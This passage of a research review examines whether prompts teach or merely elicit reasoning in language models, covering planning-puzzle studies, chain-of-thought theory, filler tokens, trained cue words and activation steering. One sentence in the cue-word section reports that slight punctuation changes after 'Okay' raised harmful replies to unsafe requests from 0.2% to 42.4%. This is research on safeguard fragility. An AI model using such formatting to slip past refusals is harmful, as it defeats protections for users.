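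*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a model's general method limits what prompting can do. A predictor is trained on sequences of flips from coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After h heads and t tails, its best forecast of the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Suppose the predictor is then used on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After a long run of heads, the correct forecast levels off at 80%, but the predictor's forecast keeps climbing, reaching 92% after ten heads in a row. A prompt containing hundreds of flips, four-fifths of them heads, could hold the forecast near 80%, but the forecast would then hardly move if the coin were the 20% kind. No prompt makes the predictor behave correctly for both kinds. Even soft prompts could not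 fully remove the problem, while retraining the weights gave more flexibility.

The prompt could give the coin-flip predictor any amount of evidence, but training had already fixed how it would revise its forecast. A large language model has learned from far more than coin flips and has many more ways of revising a conclusion, so this limit may rarely matter for it.

If the reply about general methods counts every task a model picks up from examples as one it could already do, then "no prompt adds a capability" cannot be refuted, but only because "capability" again means success under some prompt. In any ordinary sense, a model that needed three examples to learn a rule did not know the rule before. The objection therefore succeeds against the general claim that prompts cannot teach, but it has much less force against the narrower claim about "weigh the evidence", because that prompt contains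 no examples to learn from.

### Supplying the procedure for stacking blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested prompts at several of these levels on one easy puzzle. Lettered blocks start unstacked, and the model has to list the moves that build them into a single stack in a given order. The solution is to find the block that goes at the bottom and add the others one by one. The table shows the percentage of 261 problems that each model solved.

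| What the prompt added | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| What makes a plan valid, with annotated examples | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Worked examples of a method for any arrangement of blocks | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Worked examples of a method for single stacks | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The instruction to think step by step added at most two points, while examples that demonstrated a method added between 14 and 56. The instruction helped much more on another task in the study, in which GPT-4-Turbo had to determine whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. There, the instruction alone raised accuracy from 56% to 96%, and worked examples raised it to 99%. The natural interpretation, which is close to what the argument predicts, is that GPT-4-Turbo already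 had a procedure for tracking the coin, which the instruction was enough to trigger, but had no reliable procedure for planning a stack.

Stechly and colleagues go further and conclude that even the worked examples did not teach the models an algorithm. The examples used stacks of two and three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the test stacks grew to as many as 20, although the same method works at any height. On another task, joining the last letters of a list of words, models given worked examples still produced the right letters for long lists, but in the wrong order or number. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a similar result in the Game of 24, where the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Models copied the style of the worked examples but often missed the solution.

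Alternatively, the models may have learned the method but made slips, which become more likely with more steps. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out for long arithmetic expressions. They tested every model on all 118 single-digit sums that could come up, and the models got them all right but still failed on long expressions. This shows that the individual sums were not the problem. It doesn't test the bookkeeping, such as finding the next bracket to simplify in a long line of symbols, where slips would also increase with length.

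### Supplying the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi

A year later, researchers at Apple reported that giving models the algorithm for solving a puzzle did not improve their accuracy. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The result was the same for a second puzzle, which involved swapping two colours of checkers in a row.

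This result does not belong with the stacking study as evidence that supplied procedures do not help, because the models very probably knew the algorithm before the Apple researchers supplied it. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. If the models already knew the algorithm, the prompt added nothing new, and they failed because they could not execute hundreds of moves without a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, will solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks almost never. This does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than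 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks.

Lawsen's main objection is that long solutions exceed the models' token limits. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a solution for N disks takes about 10(2^N − 1) tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, which would need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, citing a reply that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

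Later tests went against that explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No reply ran out of tokens, and the researchers concluded that length was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they struggled with four or more disks and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

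Lawsen's other, decisive complaint concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple researchers had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which made the puzzle impossible to solve, and had counted every reply as a failure. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. Some of the original failures stand, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in training data.

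These results describe models from 2025 or earlier, and the sizes at which those models failed are weak evidence about current ones. Even in 2025, Shojaee and colleagues noted that reasoning models such as o1 had done much better on planning puzzles than earlier models. By May 2026 a general-purpose model had solved the unit distance problem, for which there was no known algorithm to put in a prompt. Developers achieved much of this progress by changing the weights, which is consistent with the argument. But the progress also leaves fewer tasks for which a model lacks the procedure. GPT-4 needed someone to show it how to stack blocks, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a current model needs the same help to judge a drivers' survey against accident figures.

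## How writing out steps lets the same model compute more

A person who cannot multiply 4,718 by 3,926 in their head can usually do it on paper, though the paper neither teaches them multiplication nor reveals a product they already knew. A prompt that gets a language model to write intermediate steps can help in much the same way. The model applies its weights many more times before it answers, though the prompt does not change those weights and need not supply a procedure. Such a prompt could therefore raise accuracy without creating a skill or uncovering an answer that the model had already worked out.

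### One pass and many

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, using the lists from the layer below for that token and the tokens before it. After the top layer, the model has to produce a token. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of processing for that token, whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a page of algebra. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

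Each token the model writes enters the first layer on the next pass. A result that took all 60 layers to reach is now an input, and the model has another 60 layers to build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is a good example. Parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if the number is even. Suppose the string is 1011010011.

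To answer immediately, the model must use all ten bits in a single pass, because flipping any one of them changes the answer. A shortcut that ignored any bit would be right only half the time on random strings. The network could combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, finishing ten bits in four rounds. It could also count the 1s and check whether the total is even.

If the model writes as it goes, it can keep a running parity instead. With x_i for the i-th bit and p_i for the parity of the first i bits, starting from p_0 = 0, the rule is

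p_i = (p_(i−1) + x_i) mod 2

In words, a 1 changes the running parity and a 0 leaves it alone.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is 0, which is correct because the string has six 1s. Each entry depends only on the entry before it and one new bit, so each pass only has to change a digit or copy it.

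A large model has more than enough layers to handle ten bits in one pass. The two methods differ more as the string grows, because writing out the work takes more steps but no harder ones. Li and colleagues show that if a model rounds its internal numbers to a fixed precision, no fixed number of layers can determine parity for strings of every length. If the precision can grow slowly with the length of the string, a single pass can count the 1s and so determine parity.

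Counting doesn't help when order matters, such as when a model has to work out where one of five cups ends up after a series of rearrangements. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this kind of problem. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement could solve it, while accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of the five positions.

This comparison might have been unfair, because models trained on written steps also get more information during training. The researchers therefore trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without feeding them back in as text. Those models had the same extra information and still did not solve the task well. The models trained on written steps did better because their intermediate results were fed back in as text.

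### What the theorems show

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a model can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. The middle column below gives only a rough idea of scale, because the theorems concern how the number of steps grows with input length.

| Steps written | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
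|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Slightly more at most; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no reasoning problem that benefits |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Also anything a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do in one reading, such as following the cups |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
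| Any polynomial | More still | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits on a model that writes no steps assume that its internal numbers have limited precision. Most of these limits also rely on a conjecture, widely held among complexity theorists, that a fixed number of parallel rounds cannot do everything that step-by-step computation can. The results about what written steps make possible assume small changes to the standard design and a simplified attention that gives equal weight to each token it selects.

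*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. Both use a limited set of numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the number of layers is fixed, a model that answers directly has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve an arithmetic expression of any length by writing out the steps, simplifying one operation at a time. For the equations, four layers are enough.

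A small network can manage the longer task of writing out the steps because only the direct answer requires the whole calculation to fit in one pass. Feng and colleagues also trained models on both tasks and on two further problems. Direct answers were mostly below 60% accurate. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned to produce correct ones, even for inputs longer than those in training.

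Like the proof that a transformer can run any program written in its prompt, these positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Feng and colleagues set aside the question of how a prompt triggers the steps.

The limits are more general, since they apply however a model got its weights. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that replacing a chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content reduces any transformer to what a fixed number of passes can compute. They tested this by asking small transformers for the final orientation of an object, with 60 possible orientations, after a series of rotations. Models trained to write every intermediate orientation were always right, for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those chains with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected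 from guessing.

He and colleagues also measured how far a model could get in a single pass. Networks with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. This is what one would expect if the number of layers limits how much a network can compute in one pass. A deeper network can do more, but it still has a limit.

### Tokens that say nothing

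If longer replies help because they give the model more computation, perhaps their content doesn't matter. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of meaningless dots, between the question and the answer.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers from scratch on the 3SUM puzzle. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. With twelve strings, models that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing. Models that first produced a row of dots got 100%. On a second puzzle, about pairs, accuracy was 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with dots first and 95.1% with written reasoning steps first.

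The dots help because the network computes something at every position, whatever token is there. At one dot it can add the first string to the second while at another it adds the first to the third, and a later layer can look for a string that completes one of the pairs, all in one pass. But a dot can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, because it is the same dot whatever the network has computed. Filler therefore lets the network do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so it doesn't help the model follow the cups through a long series of moves.

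The models in this experiment also needed unusual training. Half of their examples had dots, and the other half had chains that listed the pairwise sums in a fixed order, so that no entry depended on an earlier one. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. When they tried chains closer to the way people work, in which the result of one step determines the next, the models failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine training runs. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks.

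Some more recent models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models fairly easy competition problems and had them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51%. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59%. GPT-4.1 did not improve significantly on those problems, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% with filler, although repeating the problem improved its accuracy.

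In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains on some tasks. DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They read the network's internal states and found intermediate values of the calculation at the positions of the dots, laid out in the same order as in an ordinary pass without filler. When DeepSeek V3 wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So even a frontier model seems to use dots to spread one pass over more positions, and it works differently when it writes out its steps.

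In the town council's case, if adding "weigh the evidence" to the prompt makes the model's verdict more accurate, some of the gain could come from the space that three paragraphs take up, even if they are boilerplate. That share is probably small when a problem requires many steps that build on each other. Opus 4.5 solved 91% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason in writing, so filler recovered only a small part of the gain from written reasoning. He and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, finish its chain of thought on the 2024 AIME and then replaced the chain with filler. Its accuracy fell by 82 points.

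### Where written steps help

If serial computation explains the benefit, written steps should help most on problems where each result feeds into the next. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found roughly this pattern. A chain of thought improved performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

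They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. On commonsense and reading comprehension questions, the models did about equally well with or without them.

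Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving those equations. Written steps mainly improved execution. The models did better still when they wrote only the plan and passed it to a conventional solver.

None of these tasks quite matches the council's question. The closest may be a set of murder mysteries in which a suspect needs a motive, the means and an opportunity, and the model has to infer each from a story. Written steps gave moderate gains there, which is encouraging, but the mysteries have a rule for combining the clues, and the council has none for combining accident figures with a survey. The council's question also involves only three facts and one important comparison, so it needs very little serial computation. If the instruction improves the verdict, it more likely does so by getting the model to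 mention the other junctions at all. Serial computation could matter more with hundreds of observations, where the model might need to keep a written count.

Asking for steps also helps a model less if it writes them anyway, as OpenAI's advice to users implies. In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each under every condition. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation.

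| Model | Trained to reason before answering | Change in average accuracy with "Think step by step" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

The phrase also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to reply. The gains in the first three rows are partly due to the baseline prompt, which told the models not to explain. Many recent models write out steps by default, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for steps had little effect. The phrase also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts was 17 percentage points lower than when it answered directly, apparently because longer replies introduced occasional errors into questions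 it could otherwise answer.

### When longer chains hurt

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, seems to contradict the theory. The researchers built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned one group of models to write the proof before the verdict and another to give only the verdict. Both groups trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

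Writing the proof helped on tasks that contain a wide variety of statements with fairly short proofs, which the researchers call boule-shaped. It hurt on baguette-shaped tasks, where the statements are much alike and the proofs can be long. It hurt most on a family of statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored up to 50 points higher when it skipped the proof.

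The models in this study had to write proofs longer than any they had seen in training, and many never reached a verdict. The theorems suggest that written steps should help most with these long proofs, but they describe only what a transformer could do with the right weights. Leaving aside the unfinished proofs, the models that wrote proofs generally made fewer mistakes about which statements were true. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, Tong and Çakar add that long traces dilute the information the model needs. Some of the narrow tasks also allow shortcuts. In one, the model only has to check whether a proposition appears in a list, which it can do in a single pass.

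The study used fine-tuning on formal proofs, so the 50-point result doesn't apply to a chat model prompted to think step by step. The results do show that a longer chain has drawbacks, and that the extra depth helps only if the model can complete the chain correctly.

### Each step has to be within reach

Writing out steps splits a long computation into many short ones, which helps only if the model can do each short one. In the parity example, the model has to find the next bit and determine whether to change the running value. A model that could not do this would still write ten digits, but the last one would be right only about half the time.

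He and colleagues tested the condition directly with their rotating object. They trained some models to write the orientation after every rotation and others to write it only after every second rotation, or less often. Only the models that wrote every orientation solved the task. The others never did better than guessing.

This result is surprising because a four-layer network in the same study could follow about 30 rotations in one pass, so combining two at a time should have been easy. But that network had received the correct orientation at every position during training, and the models that skipped steps presumably never learned to combine rotations without that information. A step is therefore "within reach" only if the model has learned to do it in one pass, and what it has learned can be much less than its layers allow.

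The model also has to do each step reliably. When He and colleagues described the rotations in words, with a table of what each one does, Qwen3-32B gave the correct final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Small errors add up here, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. Both figures are consistent with a model that gets each rotation right a little less than 90% of the time, independently of the others.

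In the town council example, any recent model can compare the two falls in accidents. It is less clear whether a model can decide how much the drivers' survey should count. A long multiplication breaks down into single-digit sums that a model can do one at a time, but nobody has a comparable list of small steps for judging a survey. If the model cannot make that judgment in a single pass, telling it to write more will help only if it can find smaller judgments that add up to the larger one.

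## The view that reasoning is latent and a prompt brings it out

Another possibility is that the model can already make such judgments but seldom does so unprompted. Many researchers take this view of reasoning in general. On their account, pre-training has given a model ways to work through a problem, but the training data also contains many questions followed by a bare answer, and the model often continues in that style. A prompt such as "think step by step" makes the model more likely to work through the problem instead.

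The main argument for the view is that a prompt can improve a model's answers without containing enough information to explain the improvement. Suppose researchers add the same two tokens to the start of every reply, and the share of 500 mathematics problems that a model solves rises from 42% to 78%. Two fixed tokens cannot contain the answers to 180 more problems, and if they are as bland as "Okay", they don't describe a method either. The solutions must therefore come from the model's weights.

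The argument fails if the added text supplies a method, as worked examples can. It also fails if any extra text would have helped as much, because the gain might then come from the additional computation. And it doesn't establish how the reasoning got into the weights or how reliable it is.

### Openings the model nearly chose

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models only a question followed by "A:", with no instruction. With this prompt, picking the most probable token at every step usually produces a bare answer. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens, then let the model continue each one by picking the most probable token at every step.

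One question asks for the total price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. By default, Google's PaLM 2 incorrectly answered $60. When its reply began with the tenth most probable opening instead, it worked through the prices and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten replies without using the correct answer, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each final answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the probability of the model's second most likely token from that of its most likely one, then averaged these gaps. The average was 0.029 for the $60 reply and 0.994 for the $64 one. For the first 100 school-level word problems in GSM8K, the reply with the highest average contained a chain of thought 88% of the time.

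Picking that reply raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2% for the largest PaLM 2 model, close to the 67.8% that the same model scored after instruction training. For Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Both gains came without a prompt asking the model to reason. A step-by-step prompt scored higher than this method on PaLM 2 (75.1%) but lower on Mistral (17.5%).

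The method helped much less on harder tasks. PaLM 2's accuracy at saying whether a coin was still heads up rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four (guessing gives 50%). Correct chains turned up mainly when the solution took one or two steps. On long arithmetic expressions, the model tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Although Wang and Zhou favour the latent view, they concluded that on artificial tasks like these, worked examples in a prompt mostly teach the model a procedure rather than bring out one it already has, because the model mostly copies the method they show.

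### Two tokens in place of a training run

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, looked for a single opening that would work on every problem. They call such an opening a cue. Their main model was Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the data it trained the model on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they noticed that half of the model's correct replies began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. (The prompt's last sentence lacked a full stop, and the model was supplying it.)

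They then searched for cues without using any answer key. For 30 practice problems, they listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to write. They had the model continue from each opening 16 times per problem, and measured how far the final answers agreed. Their measure was entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the 16 replies that gave answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. The researchers averaged H over the 30 problems and kept the opening with the lowest average. For Olmo it was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A later test of 500 openings against the real answers placed this cue eighth, 1.1 points behind the best.

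The next table gives the percentage of problems Olmo-3-7B solved on a single attempt. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks, and AMC is a school competition like the AIME.

| Test | Base model | Base model with the cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
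| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |

The cue did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the first three tests but fell short on the two competitions, so it does not fully replace the training for this model. With Qwen3-14B, a larger base model, the cue "Alright," matched the trained version on AIME, scoring 30.0% against 26.6%.

Every prompt in these mathematics tests already told the model to work step by step. Olmo therefore scored 42% with that well-known instruction, and opening with "Okay" added another 36 points. The researchers also ran a prompt optimiser that, unlike their own search, used information about which answers were correct. It chose an explicit instruction as the opening, "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0%, lower than "Okay".

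Random openings did not help. Ten of them, some made entirely of random tokens and some with one random token after the blank line, scored between 27% and 47%. The cue lengthened the average reply from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but other openings produced replies about twice as long as the cue's and scored below the base model with no cue. When the researchers cut every reply off at the same length, the cue was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Extra computation may explain some of the gain, but it can't explain why the cue beat openings that produced longer replies.

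The strongest sign that the model already had the capability is that, given 16 tries per problem, it solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once without the cue, compared with 95.4% with it. The cue barely changed which problems the model could solve but greatly changed how often it solved them, which is close to a textbook case of a latent capability.

Reinforcement learning seems to have had much the same effect on this model. It raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the trained and base models made similar predictions from the same text. Wang and colleagues also had each model finish replies that the other had started. The base model got 77.7% right when it continued from the trained model's openings, while the trained model got only 43.7% right when it continued from the base model's.

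### "Chicken" and "duck duck goose"

"Okay" may have this effect because of Olmo's training data. In the last phase of pre-training, Olmo's developers trained it on a mixture that included many synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which opened with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before this phase, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mixture, and repeated a tenth of the training.

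A model trained on the unedited mixture scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its replies opened with "Chicken". When asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it began a problem about chicken nuggets. A model trained on the edited mixture scored 37.2% with the same opening, close to the 38.3% for "Okay". It wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In other contexts, it still used the word for a bird or a food. With the full length of training, accuracy after "Chicken" was 77% for the edited model and 18% for the unedited model.

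"Okay" kept working after the edit, probably because the model had learned some of the association earlier in pre-training. In another edit, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. Accuracy after "Okay" fell to 0.2%, because the model now followed it with an unrelated question.

They then did the same with an instruction in the prompt and no supplied opening for the reply, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the training mixture.

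| Instruction in the prompt | Unedited training data | Edited training data |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4% | 16.5% |

These scores are low because the models had only a tenth of the usual training. The differences are also much smaller than in the chicken experiment. "Think step by step" gained 2.7 points too, so the edit did more than transfer an association, but "duck duck goose" gained about seven points more.

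This shows that the effect of the words depends on what followed them in training. Wang and colleagues contrast such associations with the meaning of an instruction, but the distinction is less sharp than it seems. Since "duck duck goose" replaced "step by step" everywhere in the mixture, one could say that it had come to mean "step by step" in those documents, much as a word means whatever its speakers use it for. The experiment rules out anything special about the original words, but not the possibility that a model learns a usable meaning for a phrase from the text around it.

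"Okay" is better evidence for association, since it isn't an instruction in ordinary English. Changes to the punctuation and spacing around it that a reader would hardly notice also had large effects. When users made unsafe requests, replies that opened with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" contained harmful content 0.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for replies that opened with "Okay" and a comma, without the blank line.

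The experiments support the view that the capability was in the weights before anyone wrote the prompt, but they also show that a prompt brings out whatever the training data associated with it, which might not be reasoning. One candidate opening, the word "Problem", made the network's internal activity more like its activity on training documents about how to reason. In one reply, the model wrote a "Fine-grained rationale" with a list of steps but never calculated the answer. Accuracy with this opening was 6.3%. An instruction such as "weigh the evidence" could have the same effect.

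### A switch inside the network

Other researchers have changed the network's internal activity directly instead of through text. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features active at the start of a reply when the prompt asked for steps and when it asked for a direct answer. From the features whose activity differed most, they chose one that improved accuracy when they artificially increased its activity.

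They then asked for a direct answer and raised that one feature only at the first token. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open instruction-trained model, compared with 79.3% when the prompt asked for steps. The replies averaged 83 tokens, about a third as long as those from the step-by-step prompt.

To check whether the feature merely tracks wordiness or phrases like "first" and "next", the researchers wrote a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem in a step-by-step format, using such words, without calculating anything. This prompt activated the feature even less than asking for a direct answer did, while several differently worded requests to think or explain activated it strongly. The test helps distinguish reasoning from its imitation, but not completely, because the feature could be responding to the ban on calculation.

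Suppressing the feature and related features had the opposite effect. In Qwen3-4B, turning down 25 such features while the model wrote out steps cut accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies were slightly longer than before. The suppression did not disable the model entirely, since it still scored 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles under the same treatment.

He, Xiong and colleagues describe the feature as a signal that the model has entered a reasoning mode, and they found that stronger activation did not make a correct answer more likely. Raising the activation did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was 28.7% before and 28.2% after. Asking the model for steps reduced accuracy to 20.7%. Part of that drop may be an artefact of a length limit, which probably cut off many replies before they reached an answer,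 since Qwen3-4B's step-by-step replies to the same questions averaged 510 tokens with hardly any variation. Even without that artefact, switching into reasoning mode helps only if the model has the knowledge the question requires.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Even if one cue at the start is enough for school arithmetic, longer problems may need several, each at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to build a reasoning model from a base model this way in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the model write such sentences.

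The base model then wrote the reply while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to identify which kind of step was due and steered the base model in the corresponding direction. With a base model of 32 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. On MATH-500 it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, well short of the reasoning model's 95.8%. The researchers steered only about 12% of the tokens. When they chose the kind of step at random, most of the gain disappeared, and when they steered in random directions, the model got worse.

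An earlier version of the paper concluded that reasoning models use capabilities that base models already have. The revised version limits this conclusion to models trained by reinforcement learning. For four such models, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. It closed only 11% for four models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation teaches a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use the ones it already has. They acknowledge that their method may just be worse at finding the right directions in distilled models.

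However, knowing when to use a reasoning skill is a large thing to leave out. The hybrid got its timing from a trained reasoning model that read the draft as it grew, and nobody has shown that a prompt could supply the same timing. If the council's model can compare two junctions but doesn't identify that the comparison matters here, it lacks exactly this timing.

One case falls between having a mechanism and lacking it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders, often after writing "Wait". They found a direction in the activity of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking in a reasoning model built from it, but not in the base model itself. Training apparently put an existing part of the network to a new use, so finding such a part in a base model isn't enough to show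 that the model could already do the task.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates or elicits

The latent view applies to today's reasoning models as well as to prompts if reinforcement learning only raises the odds of reasoning that a base model already does occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

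Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. The base model answered 25 GSM8K questions correctly less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one chain was sound. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME questions, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern also held for programming, where the researchers point out that a program is very unlikely to pass all of its tests by accident. They conclude that this kind of training makes good reasoning more frequent but slightly narrows the range of problems a model can solve, whereas distillation can widen it.

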